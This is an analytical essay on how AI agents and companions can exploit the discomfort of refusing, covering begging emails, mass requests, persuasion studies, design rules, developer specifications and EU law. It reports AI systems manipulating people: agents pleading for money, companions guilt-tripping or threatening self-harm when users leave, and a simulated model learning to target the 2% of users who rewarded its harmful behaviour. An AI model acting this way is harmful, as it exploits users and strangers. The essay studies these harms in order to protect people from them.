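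Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. That may be true, but the platform gave its agents a shrinking budget and a way to contact people, so pleas for money were predictable. iLands has since added an unsubscribe link.

An agent that needs money doesn't always beg for it. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) reproduces an email from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its rules barred it from claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. The agent told Schneier its goal, described the obstacles it had met online and added "No ask."

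### Did anyone comply?

We know about these cases because somebody was annoyed or impressed enough to write about them, so they can't show how often agents behave this way or how often people give in. Matias (2026) was still asking in November whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

The known successes are few. iLands advertises that an agent called Pip got a reply and a paid commission after writing to the philosopher Henry Shevlin, and that another agent licensed two songs for $100. The platform had more than 77,000 active agents in October 2026 and has a strong incentive to publicise its best results. Many of the emails its agents sent included complaints that they weren't earning anything. A different sales agent won no customers, even though Danjou, in *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, found its email relevant and well informed.

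Agents can get people's attention more easily than their money. Shevlin also received an email from an agent built by Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, who had given it web access, a lasting memory and limited credit. Fast Company reports that the agent discussed one of Shevlin's recent papers in some depth and wrote that his work addressed "questions I actually face". After Shevlin posted about the email, more agents wrote to him with questions.

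Schiavo's *PRIMARY HOPE* has the clearest account of giving in. In June 2025, she read that a group of AI agents organising an event considered her their "primary hope". She didn't believe the agents would feel joy or frustration about it, but the phrase appealed to her ego, and she sent three emails in 24 hours offering to help. She suspects the flattery wasn't intentional. She also knew that people were looking forward to the event, which was a good reason to help whatever the agents had called her.

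## What changes when agents can ask millions of people?

Only a few people have reported giving an agent what it asked for, but an agent that contacts enough people doesn't need a high success rate. In the earlier example of 100 people and a five-dollar favour, pressure alone produced 30 extra favours when refusing felt as bad as losing $3, and 10 when it felt as bad as losing $1. If refusing a person feels like losing $3 and refusing an agent feels like losing $1, a volunteer who asks 100 people gets 30 extra favours, while an agent that asks 100,000 people gets 10,000.

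The harm also grows with the number of requests. Compared with a request that people can refuse without discomfort, pressure from the human asker leaves each person $1.05 worse off on average, and pressure from the machine leaves them $0.45 worse off. Although each machine request does less harm, 100,000 of them cost people $45,000 in total.

Call centres and junk mail also reach millions of people, so this arithmetic doesn't show that AI agents add a new risk. They would add one only if they were cheaper than earlier mass appeals, applied pressure more effectively, or lacked something that holds human askers back.

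### What a request costs

An agent can write a personal email for almost nothing. The average iLands agent spends about 23 cents a day on everything it does, based on prices given by iLands' founder. Phone calls cost more. *The Economics of AI Voice Agents at Scale*, by the vendor SimbaVoice, estimates that an AI call costs $0.10 to $0.25 a minute, compared with $3 to $6 for an American call-centre worker. The human figure looks inflated, because it implies that workers talk for only about 7 to 14 minutes of each paid hour. The research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, more than many offshore workers cost. But resolving such a problem usually takes far more computing than asking for a favour.

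AI makes requests easier to write, and public bodies already seem to be receiving more of them as a result. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge to AI. Some German social courts largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. In Britain, an organisation of local government lawyers says most complaints are now ten times as long as they used to be, and the longest it knows of runs to about 200 pages, according to a Guardian report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026). *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AI plays some part in roughly half of the emails that one Labour MP's staff receive.

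Some increases are small. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak. Schmitz and colleagues also chose cases in which somebody had already pointed to AI, so their collection can't show how much of the growth AI caused. In almost all of these cases, a person used a chatbot to write the text and did the rest by hand, so they show what happens when writing takes less effort but provide little evidence about agents that ask on their own. The requests also went to institutions, which don't feel awkward about saying no, although their staff may.

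### An asker that can't be embarrassed

Most people dislike being refused when they ask for a favour. Suppose a favour is worth $4 to the asker, 30% of strangers would do it, and each refusal feels as bad as losing $2. Asking one stranger brings in $1.20 on average (30% of $4), but the expected embarrassment is as bad as losing $1.40 (70% of $2), so a sensible person doesn't ask. An agent has no embarrassment to weigh. If each message costs one cent, sending it is worthwhile even when only one person in 100 agrees, because 1% of $4 is four cents.

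Real people probably hold back even more than this, because they expect more refusals than they get, as Flynn and Lake's participants did. As a result, everyone else receives many fewer requests. An agent can correct this overestimate by counting the replies it gets.

Evidence from public services suggests that effort and discomfort deter people from making requests. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, argues that governments ration demand by making procedures hard to use, often deliberately, and that AI undoes this. Schmitz and colleagues include the emotional toll of dealing with officials among the burdens agents could take over. They also mention an app for requesting city services in Boston, which increased reports by 33% without any AI. The app spared people effort as well as any awkwardness, so the figure doesn't show the effect of embarrassment alone. Nobody seems to have measured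 how many more favours people request when an agent asks on their behalf.

An agent's principal can still be embarrassed by its requests. The organisers of AI Village stopped their agents from emailing strangers after people complained, and the founder of iLands apologised for his platform's begging emails. But a person who feels foolish after one refusal may not ask again, whereas the AI Village organisers acted only after their agents had sent hundreds of emails.

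### Testing and tailoring the words

A fundraiser who speaks to 100 people might notice that one opening line works twice as well as another, but not that it works a tenth better. Reliably telling an 11% success rate from a 10% one requires trying each wording on about 15,000 people. An agent that sends 100,000 requests could run that test three times. In an interview for TechNadu's *AI Calling*, a specialist in automated phone calls says scammers already use AI to test quickly which messages work best. Advertisers have tested wording on large audiences for years, but testing whole conversations this way is new.

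The gains from learning across many conversations seem modest so far. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued about politics with 76,977 British adults. In some conversations, a second model that had learned from earlier conversations chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. On a 100-point scale of agreement, this moved people 2.3 points further when the chatbot was an openly available model, but only about 0.6 points further when it was a leading commercial one. Using information about the individual added 0.43 points on average, so fears of perfectly personalised persuasion look exaggerated, at least for political opinions.

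In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions, which meant giving their name and email address on another website. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. How much a chatbot changed people's opinions did not predict how many of them signed.

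The second petition experiment compared eight strategies, including arousing emotion, building up from small commitments and making people anticipate regret. The increase in signing ranged from 16.2 points for information about the issue to 23.7 for a mixture of all the others. That 7.5-point difference is small, but over 100,000 conversations it would amount to 7,500 signatures. None of the eight strategies tested politeness or guilt about refusing on its own. Emotional wording may not help much with donations. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews recent experiments in which emotional language and expressed personality changed how much people trusted a charity's chatbot without consistently changing how much they gave.

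The example's assumption that a machine gets fewer favours than a person may also be wrong when the machine can argue. In the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people had a typed conversation with Claude or a professional fundraiser, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

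The researchers had told Claude to explain what donations achieve, so much of the increase probably came from making the cause seem more worthwhile (a higher v in v + s > c). Pressure could have contributed, since participants also rated Claude higher for making them anticipate regret. The fundraisers usually work face to face, where refusing should be harder. When the researchers asked the same people for a new donation about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect of either conversation.

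### Asking again

People usually give up after hearing "no" three times, but an agent can keep asking for months. If each request had an independent 10% chance of success, about 41% of people would agree to at least one of five requests (1 − 0.9⁵). The true figure would be lower, because someone who has refused once is more likely than average to refuse again and may be annoyed at being asked again.

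There is very little evidence on whether machines gain compliance by asking repeatedly. The petition and donation experiments each measured the result of one conversation. In the Chinese debt study, the human callers phoned borrowers more often than the AI did, so machines don't always ask more often than people. The closest case is the companion that kept asking its user whether she loved it, but she was already attached to it, and repeated emails from a stranger are much easier to ignore.

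### Nobody to answer for it

Someone asked for a favour by an agent, unlike someone asked by a neighbour, may not know who wanted it or who will remember a refusal. This makes it harder to judge whether the request is fair and harder to complain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Platforms for building agents generally leave this disclosure to the companies that use them. Six of the 30 also make their visits to websites look like an ordinary person's browsing.

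A missing document doesn't prove that an agent stays silent about being an AI. Even if the agent says it is an AI, people may not know whom it works for. This problem is not new, since many charities hire outside firms to knock on doors for them.

It isn't clear that hiding the principal increases compliance. People might find a request easier to refuse when they can't picture anyone being disappointed. The larger problem may be that an unknown sender has no reputation to lose and so has less reason to stop.

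### If people stop listening

The estimate of 10,000 favours assumes that everyone reads the agent's message and feels slightly bad about refusing. People who receive many such messages could change in two ways, which have very different effects:

| Situation | Requests sent | Requests read | Favours won by pressure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person asks | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| A machine asks | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
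| People delete 99% of machine requests unread | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| People read them but feel no discomfort about refusing | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Deleting messages unread gives people only limited protection. The agent still gets more favours than the volunteer unless people read fewer than about 300 of its 100,000 requests, and its owner can make up for the deleted messages by sending more. Feeling no discomfort about refusing is a better defence, because when that discomfort (s) is zero, pressure gets the agent no favours however many people it asks.

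Ignoring machines has a downside too. Half the people in the example would have been glad to do the favour, but they won't learn of it if they delete the message. If they can't tell which messages come from machines, they will also delete some from people. The volunteer, who used to get 80 favours from 100 requests, gets only 40 if people delete half the requests.

### Courtesy as a shared resource

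That loss falls on people who sent no unwanted messages. Courtesy is somewhat like a common pasture, which benefits each herder who uses it but which all of them lose if they overgraze it. Suppose one more message earns its sender 10 cents on average, but makes people slightly less willing to answer anyone, at a total cost of $5 spread over 1,000 senders. The sender bears only half a cent of that cost, so it pays for this sender, and every other, to send another message even though it does fifty times as much harm as good.

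Something like this has already happened to the telephone. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that Americans receive more than 50 billion robocalls a year, of which nearly 30 billion are unwanted telemarketing and scams. Many people no longer answer unknown numbers, and a couple in WSOC TV's *Unwanted calls* (2026) were considering giving up their landline because of repeated scam calls. The response rate for the Pew Research Center's telephone surveys also fell, from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, although mobile phones, caller ID and survey fatigue probably contributed as well as robocalls.

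AI could do the same to trust in voices. Hiya's *AI is making voice fraud worse both in volume and in targeting* describes a survey of more than 12,000 people, in which 31% said that within the past year they had received a call that imitated the voice of someone they knew. Some of them may have been mistaken, and Hiya benefits from the worry because it sells call screening. But even people who were mistaken have a reason to be curt with the next caller.

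The damage may also spread from one agent to others. According to *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people judge all AIs for the bad behaviour of one. A company whose agents write only honest and useful messages would then be judged for how other companies' agents behave.

It is much less clear whether curtness towards AI spreads to people. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked American supervisors to work with ChatGPT while expressing anger, blame, praise or no emotion. The supervisors then wrote an email, without AI, to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a critical testing step before a product's release. Those who had told ChatGPT to be ashamed of its answers wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it, with average hostility ratings of 2.08 and 1.21.

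This shows that the tone people take with a chatbot can carry over for at least a few minutes. But Bernays and colleagues report the difference between blame and praise, not between blame and a neutral tone, so kinder emails after praise may account for as much of the difference as harsher emails after blame. Participants were also told to scold, which is much harsher than the ordinary bluntness that Shao and colleagues found in most conversations with Claude.

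People seem to worry that being rude to machines does harm. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of being rude even to a rude robot, mainly because they thought it could harm other people or the person being rude. Their opinions don't show whether it does. A study of how AI requests affect people's willingness to help each other could test whether people who have spent months ignoring such requests become less willing to help a human stranger.

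### Reasons to expect less harm

The history of robocalls is also the best argument for scepticism, because cheap AI voices have not sharply increased the number of calls in the United States. The annual total has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, according to Briefly's summary of the Telecompetitor article. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports a monthly total slightly below the 2025 average. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) reports that unwanted calls are declining, five years after a crackdown began.

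Calling was already cheap before AI, so a sceptic can argue that people's limited attention will constrain agents too. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also suspect that getting people to engage is the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI. They paid participants to talk to a chatbot for about seven minutes, but few people would spend that long on an unsolicited message.

Companies that sell AI companions face a different limit, because the cruder pleas in the Harvard experiments made people want to leave the app. That risk should restrain a company that wants loyal users, but not a sender who contacts each stranger only once.

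People can also have machines refuse for them. According to WBAP's *Illegal Robocalls Still Hit Billions A Year* (2026), the US communications regulator has published guides to the call-blocking tools on phones and mobile networks. AI could refuse written requests in the same way. Wiltshire Council in England is considering using it to summarise long emails and draft first replies. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) tested inboxes that let the recipient's own agent decide what to read, which senders get priority and what a reply may reveal. How well the rules worked depended on the agents' roles, their limits on attention and the volume of messages.

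A screening agent doesn't feel awkward about saying no, so for the person it protects, s could fall to almost zero. The agent may still be open to influence. Bernays and colleagues cite evidence that some persuasion techniques that work on people also work on language models. The agent might also reject a request that its owner would gladly have granted.

The sceptics are probably right that mass appeals by agents won't work at the rates in the example for long. But the damage to courtesy will remain after people adapt. Many people adapted to robocalls by no longer answering the phone, and somebody presumably still profits from the nearly 30 billion unwanted calls made each year. Agents could repeat this with email and text messages, where people still expect a message mentioning their work to come from someone who took the trouble to read it.

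### Who is most exposed?

The best documented burden falls on people whose job is to answer. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, says public bodies must respond to a valid request even if AI wrote it. It acknowledges that such requests can be very long and repetitive, and that people may also use AI to write follow-up emails. Officials have to read these messages, and so does a caseworker in an MP's office who wants to find the real plea for help among them.

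People who already care about the cause or the sender are a second group. In the petition experiments, the increase in signing came mostly from people who had supported the petition beforehand. Someone who nearly agrees needs only a small push, such as a good argument or a little embarrassment. Universities and charities can approach such people easily. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI raise money and not replace humans?* describes Wren, an AI fundraiser at the American university William & Mary, which sends former students birthday and holiday greetings. Many wish Wren happy holidays in return. These polite replies cost nothing, and the university's account doesn't show whether they lead to larger gifts.

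There is much less evidence about lonely, older or very agreeable people, though they may plausibly find it harder to refuse. The interviews with companion users show that some people who are attached to a chatbot feel obliged to it, but they can't show whether loneliness makes others more likely to comply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI was more persuasive than people in political conversations for 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups compared. Its lead was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue. But these results concern opinions, and resisting an argument takes a different skill from refusing a plea.

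An average compliance rate could also hide a small group of people who comply very often. In the training simulation by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to single out the 2% of users who rewarded its harmful behaviour. If 2% of the public found it very hard to refuse an agent, that would be 2,000 of every 100,000 people it contacted, and a record of who had agreed would help the operator identify them. The operator would save money by asking them first next time, and might never need to contact people who refuse easily.

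## Which design choices would protect people?

An operator that knows who gives in easily has little reason to leave those people alone, so their protection depends largely on how developers build the agents. A design rule can make refusing less uncomfortable (a lower s in v + s > c), stop an agent from overstating how worthwhile a favour is (an inflated v), or reduce how many requests people receive. Hardly anyone has tested such rules on AI agents directly, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

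### Saying what the agent is and whom it works for

Disclosing that an agent is an AI corrects the belief that refusing it will disappoint a person. Loan sales fell sharply when a chatbot identified itself, which suggests that this belief can strongly affect people's decisions. Sales fell less when customers found out later in the call, so an agent that approaches a stranger should say that it is an AI in its first sentence.

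Disclosure on request protects fewer people than disclosure at the start, because people have to become suspicious before they ask. Few of the volunteers who texted with a language model for a week worked out what it was. Someone who gets a single friendly email is even less likely to ask whether an AI sent it. The rule is still worth having for long conversations, where people may have missed or forgotten the opening disclosure.

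Disclosing that an agent is a machine doesn't protect people who already know it is one. The students who left Nao switched on knew that it was a robot, and users of AI companions know that they are talking to software.

Naming the principal lets the recipient judge who is behind the request and complain to them if necessary. It should also restrain senders who have a reputation to lose. But it may not make refusing any easier. Far more passers-by gave directions to a robot when its screen showed the operator's face, and the ferry passengers took an adviser's recommendation more often after he admitted earning a bonus from it. Recipients may not want to disappoint a named principal, so s could rise.

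Where the principal's name appears may matter. In the imagined-doctor experiment, people who read about the doctor's conflict of interest on a receptionist's sheet worried less about giving offence than people who heard about it from the doctor. A fixed label beside an agent's message could similarly name the principal and state what the principal stands to gain, so that the agent never raises the subject itself. The label would be useless if it named a shell company or "our partners".

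### Taking no for an answer

A ban on claims of hurt, need or loneliness would remove the most obvious way for a machine to make refusal feel cruel. People are more likely to comply with another person's request when they feel guilty. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) pooled 47 results and found a correlation of 0.26 between inducing guilt and compliance. If an experimenter made half of a group feel guilty and half of the whole group complied, a correlation of that size would mean that about 63% of the guilty half complied, compared with 37% of the rest.

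Judging by the experiments with Jessie and Gemini, guilt seems less effective when it comes from a machine. The ban would therefore probably most help users who are already attached to an AI companion.

Such a ban is easy to get around, because a machine can suggest that it is hurt without saying so. Yun's childlike profile picture made no claim. Training can also replace a forbidden tactic with a permitted one, as it did in the simulated booking conversations. A developer who bans certain phrases therefore needs to check whether people still find the system hard to refuse.

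A broader rule is to accept a user's first goodbye. It covers the "one more thing" hook, which expressed no hurt but kept people talking longest. The rule is feasible, since Flourish never tried to keep its testers from leaving. Companies could enforce it by counting any messages sent after a user's first goodbye as failures instead of engagement.

An app could follow this rule and still plead just before the user is likely to leave, or in a notification an hour later. The rule therefore needs to be paired with a limit on repeated requests. In the earlier example of repeated requests, stopping after the first would cut the share of people who give in from about 41% to 10%.

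A limit on requests to each recipient has to cover every agent and address a principal uses. A limit on each agent would be nearly worthless, because a principal could run 50 agents and have each ask once. A limit per recipient also does nothing about an agent that asks 100,000 people once each. A ban on writing to strangers, like the one AI Village adopted, stops nearly all unwanted contact, but it also stops every useful first message.

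Of these rules, requiring an agent to accept the first refusal probably offers the most protection for the least effort. It doesn't depend on deciding whether a machine has feelings, and an auditor can check a log to see whether the agent complied.

### A plainer voice and manner

Designers could also remove the social cues that make a machine seem like a person. The evidence that this would reduce compliance is mixed. A name and small talk seemed to help the bank chatbot, but for the picture-labelling chatbot, only expressing sadness detectably changed people's willingness to help. A recorded human voice hardly made people in Zurich more honest, and students answered a long survey for a table with no face or voice.

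These results support removing expressed feelings first and changing the voice only if people could mistake it for a human's. Such a voice makes people likely to miss or disbelieve the disclosure that they are talking to an AI. A flat, mechanical manner also has drawbacks, because people with poor sight or limited reading may rely on speech that is easy to follow.

### When "you are free to refuse" gets more people to agree

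Telling people that they can say no, which seems like the simplest protection, is also known to persuasion researchers as a way of getting people to say yes. PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know* describes a 2013 review by Carpenter, covering 42 studies and more than 22,000 people, in which the phrase "but you are free to accept or refuse" doubled the chances of agreement. "Do not feel obliged" worked just as well, so the exact words don't seem to matter.

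A later review casts doubt on how well the technique works. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 74 results from 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.51). An effect of that size would raise compliance with a request from 50% to about 69%.

Only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.40. For the same request, that means compliance of about 55%, with a plausible range of 42% to 67%. These seven studies are therefore too imprecise to show whether the phrase works. Fillon and colleagues also estimated that only about 6% of experiments like these would produce a statistically significant result, compared with about 5% by chance if the phrase had no effect.

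If the phrase does raise compliance, the reason could be good or bad. People may feel less pushed and so respond more warmly to the request, as research on reactance suggests. Or the asker's show of consideration may make a bare "no" seem ruder. The effect was stronger face to face, which fits either explanation.

Schlund and colleagues argue that this kind of reassurance addresses the wrong fear, because it tells people that refusing carries no penalty when they are worried about offending the asker. In earlier versions of the phone experiment, telling people they could refuse did not make them feel freer to do so, but giving them the words "I'd rather not" did. Across the two main experiments, people given the words had about 1.5 times the odds of refusing, a result just short of statistical significance.

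The researchers suggest that a charity might welcome a script that makes donors feel freer without reducing donations much. Such a script would suit an honest charity, but also a company that wanted its requests to feel voluntary while just as many people agreed to them. Feeling free is therefore not enough to show that the pressure has gone.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying both the phrase and whether people can refuse in private. Take the earlier example, in which 100 people value a five-dollar favour at between 0 and 10 dollars. Suppose that refusing the asker directly feels as bad as losing $1, and that the phrase adds either another dollar of pressure or a dollar of goodwill:

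| Wording | Agree when answering the asker | Agree when they can refuse privately |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 60 | 50 |
| Phrase that adds pressure | 70 | 50 |
| Phrase that adds goodwill | 70 | 60 |

The public results are identical, so only the private ones show which kind of phrase it is. Reliably telling 50% from 60% would take about 390 people in each of the two private groups, a small number for a company whose agent sends thousands of messages a day. "Private" must mean that neither the agent nor its principal can see who declined. For instance, an outside researcher could hold the individual answers and report only totals.

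A phrase could also remove a dollar's worth of pressure and add a dollar's worth of goodwill. Sixty people would then agree both in public and in private. Sixty also agree in public without the phrase, so a real improvement can leave the compliance rate unchanged.

Regret is a useful second measure. Schlund and colleagues leave it as a question for future research, noting that people who agree under pressure may give worse help or back out later. A questionnaire alone could mislead, because people who were told they were free to refuse may blame themselves, rather than the asker, for agreeing. It would be better to also let everyone cancel privately a day later and to record who did the favour. If the phrase works by pressuring people, those who agreed because of it should cancel more often than others who agreed.

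### Letting software do the refusing

A screening agent works for the person who receives the request, so it can protect them even when the sender ignores every rule above. It would have to be quite accurate to be worth using. Suppose someone receives 1,000 requests a month and would want to grant 20 of them. A screener that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would block 931 of the 980 unwanted requests, but it would also block one wanted request, and 49 of the 68 requests it let through would still be unwanted.

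A better design might rewrite requests instead of rejecting them. The screener could reduce each one to who is asking, what they want, why, and what it would require, leaving out compliments and claims of hardship. People would still see the real reasons to help but feel much less discomfort about refusing. The screener could also decline requests in a standard form that never reveals whether its owner saw them. Because the refusal might have come from software, it wouldn't accuse the requester of anything.

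Screeners have weaknesses. Senders can test their wording against the same screening software until something gets through. A company that sells both the agents that make requests and the agents that screen them would have a conflict of interest. People who can't afford a screener might receive more of the requests that others block. Inbox filters also don't help when a robot makes a request in person.

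### What developers tell their models

Large developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and OpenAI revised its own, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The model should strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. It should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

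OpenAI made its firmest commitment on manipulation in the earlier *Model Spec* (2025), where it promised not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with the updated one and found these "red line" principles unchanged. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) addresses reliance by committing the company to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that does them no good. This rule applies directly to pleas to stay, provided the company measures benefit by something other than how long people stay.

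Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, lets Claude appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also tells Claude not to encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. An AI companion that pretends to be lonely would break the first rule, and a plea that keeps someone up past their bedtime would probably break the second.

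Both companies' documents give less protection to strangers whom an agent contacts. In Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users, so someone who only receives Claude's emails isn't a principal. Claude still shouldn't deceive outsiders on a principal's behalf, which would rule out inventing Priya's gratitude. But an agent could send truthful, courteous requests to 100,000 people without breaking that rule, and each recipient would have to refuse or feel rude for not answering.

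OpenAI's value of care extends to "those affected" by what the model does, and under the new version the model should follow relevant social norms. But that is a default, and users and developers can change most defaults, so the sender may be able to relax a rule that protects the recipient. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which only the company sets, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The change may matter little in practice, given what users could already tell the model to do.

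One of the Spec's examples shows the same focus on the user. OpenAI writes that a user "might regret sending an angry email", so the model can raise that possibility before helping. This protects the sender from regret, but the recipient benefits only if the sender reconsiders.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they give the model little help with difficult cases. A harder case would be a user who asks for a third warm reminder to someone who hasn't replied. Constantin reports that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so even a perfect rule would not guarantee the behaviour.

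Limits on contacting strangers probably need to be firm rules. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but accepts that rules make sense when errors would do serious harm, when judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would leave room for manipulation. Judgment is likely to be unreliable here because each message looks harmless and the damage comes from the total. A model that handles 100,000 emails one at a time has no view of that total, but the company running it can count them.

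### What the rules would cost

Fewer people help when there is less pressure. In the five-dollar example, if $3 of discomfort is removed, the asker loses 30 favours and the 100 people are better off by $105 in total. The pressure would be worthwhile overall only if each extra favour were worth more than $3.50 to the asker. Help for a robot carrying insulin might be worth that much, but the robot could say what it is carrying, and more people would then want to help. A company that wants another minute of conversation has no comparable reason to give.

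If developers write them carefully, all of these rules can still allow robots to make honest requests. A ban on claiming needs should cover invented feelings but allow statements like "I'm stuck behind this bin". If a filter blocked every mention of difficulty, the robot could only stand in silence or beep, and passers-by might not know what to do.

Many users want warmth, and users of AI companions often say it helps them. A companion could let people leave without being cold, for example by saying that it was a good conversation. Users who have chosen a romance could keep their jealous characters inside the story, with a clear way to exit that the character can't contest. The exit would spoil the illusion for some users, which is a real loss.

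Health and safety prompts are the hardest to write rules for. A medicine reminder that stopped after one "not now" would fail the person who set it up. The agent is acting for that user, who agreed to the nagging in advance, so the user's own setting can override the limit on repeats. A fire warning shouldn't stop at the first refusal either. And someone who says goodbye to a chatbot may be thinking of suicide, in which case a calm farewell would be a terrible response.

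These exceptions would tempt companies to describe ordinary pleas to stay as concern for the user's wellbeing. A companion app could say it was checking on someone's mood every time they tried to log off. An exception should therefore require a specific sign of danger, and the reply should direct the person to human help. The company should not count the longer conversation as a success.

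## What do laws already forbid?

Companies have to follow laws even when doing so becomes expensive, which isn't true of their own rules. No major law in the European Union, the United States or China bans norm exploitation as such, but lawmakers have banned practices that overlap with it, such as seriously harmful manipulation, bots that pose as people, unfair selling and chatbots that make children dependent on them.

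### The European ban on manipulative AI

The broadest of these bans is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The first proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers later added manipulation and deception, and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it.

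*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission reads the ban. The guidelines are not binding, as *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes, but they are the best available indication of how regulators will apply the text. A regulator has to establish every element of the ban: a forbidden technique, a material distortion of behaviour, an impaired decision and significant harm. Two cases from earlier sections show how demanding this test is. One is a companion app that answers a goodbye by implying that the user is hurting it. The other is a stuck delivery robot that politely asks a passer-by to move a bin.

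The app's plea when a user says goodbye could well involve a forbidden technique. The Commission includes influence that people notice but can't control or resist, so the plea doesn't have to be hidden. The ban also covers manipulation the company didn't intend, including when a system learned it from training data or because human feedback rewarded it, as the model did in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. Incidental behaviour is exempt if the company took suitable precautions, but an app that pleads after more than half of all goodbyes could hardly rely on that exception. The robot's request is much closer to what the Commission calls lawful persuasion, because it gives a true reason and leaves the choice to the passer-by.

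The technique must also distort behaviour materially, which the Commission takes to mean that it has a substantial effect. Regulators don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, only that the technique was likely to change it. They normally consider the average member of the group the system targets, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is personalised. In the experiment with Jessie, the emotional neglect reply kept people chatting for an average of 26 seconds longer than the neutral one. That effect is probably too small to qualify, but the same reply might have a much larger effect on a user who had been attached to a companion for a year.

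The distortion has to come from appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. This requirement fits deception better than politeness, because a person who moves a bin because refusing would feel rude knows exactly what they are agreeing to and why. However, the Commission mentions coercion as a possible form of distortion, so very strong pressure might be enough.

The last element, significant harm, excludes most of the remaining cases. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and regulators should weigh how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The European Commission says an AI companion could cause significant harm if it makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with a risk of suicide. It also says the ban doesn't cover a companion that is more engaging because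 it is humanlike, if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

The robot's request and a single guilt-laden goodbye are therefore almost certainly legal under Article 5. Repeating that goodbye every night for months might not be, because the Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time. The character's threat to kill himself when his user tried to leave is more likely to violate Article 5 than anything in the Harvard audit.

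A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The list does not include loneliness or difficulty saying no. An agent that learned which employees always agree and asked them first would therefore be prohibited under Article 5 only if it met every element of the general ban on manipulation.

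Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission treats the size of the fines as a reason to interpret the bans narrowly. Anyone can complain to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the bans. In May 2026, however, Rauh and colleagues described the Act as not yet enforced, and they left open whether the manipulative designs they found in companion apps break it. They want the EU to classify such apps as high-risk, which would bring stricter duties. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), it is uncertain which of the Act's categories companions belong to.

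### The duty to disclose

Article 50(1) of the AI Act is easier to enforce because it doesn't depend on harm. It requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, but it didn't delay this duty, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Companies with systems already on the market were given until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

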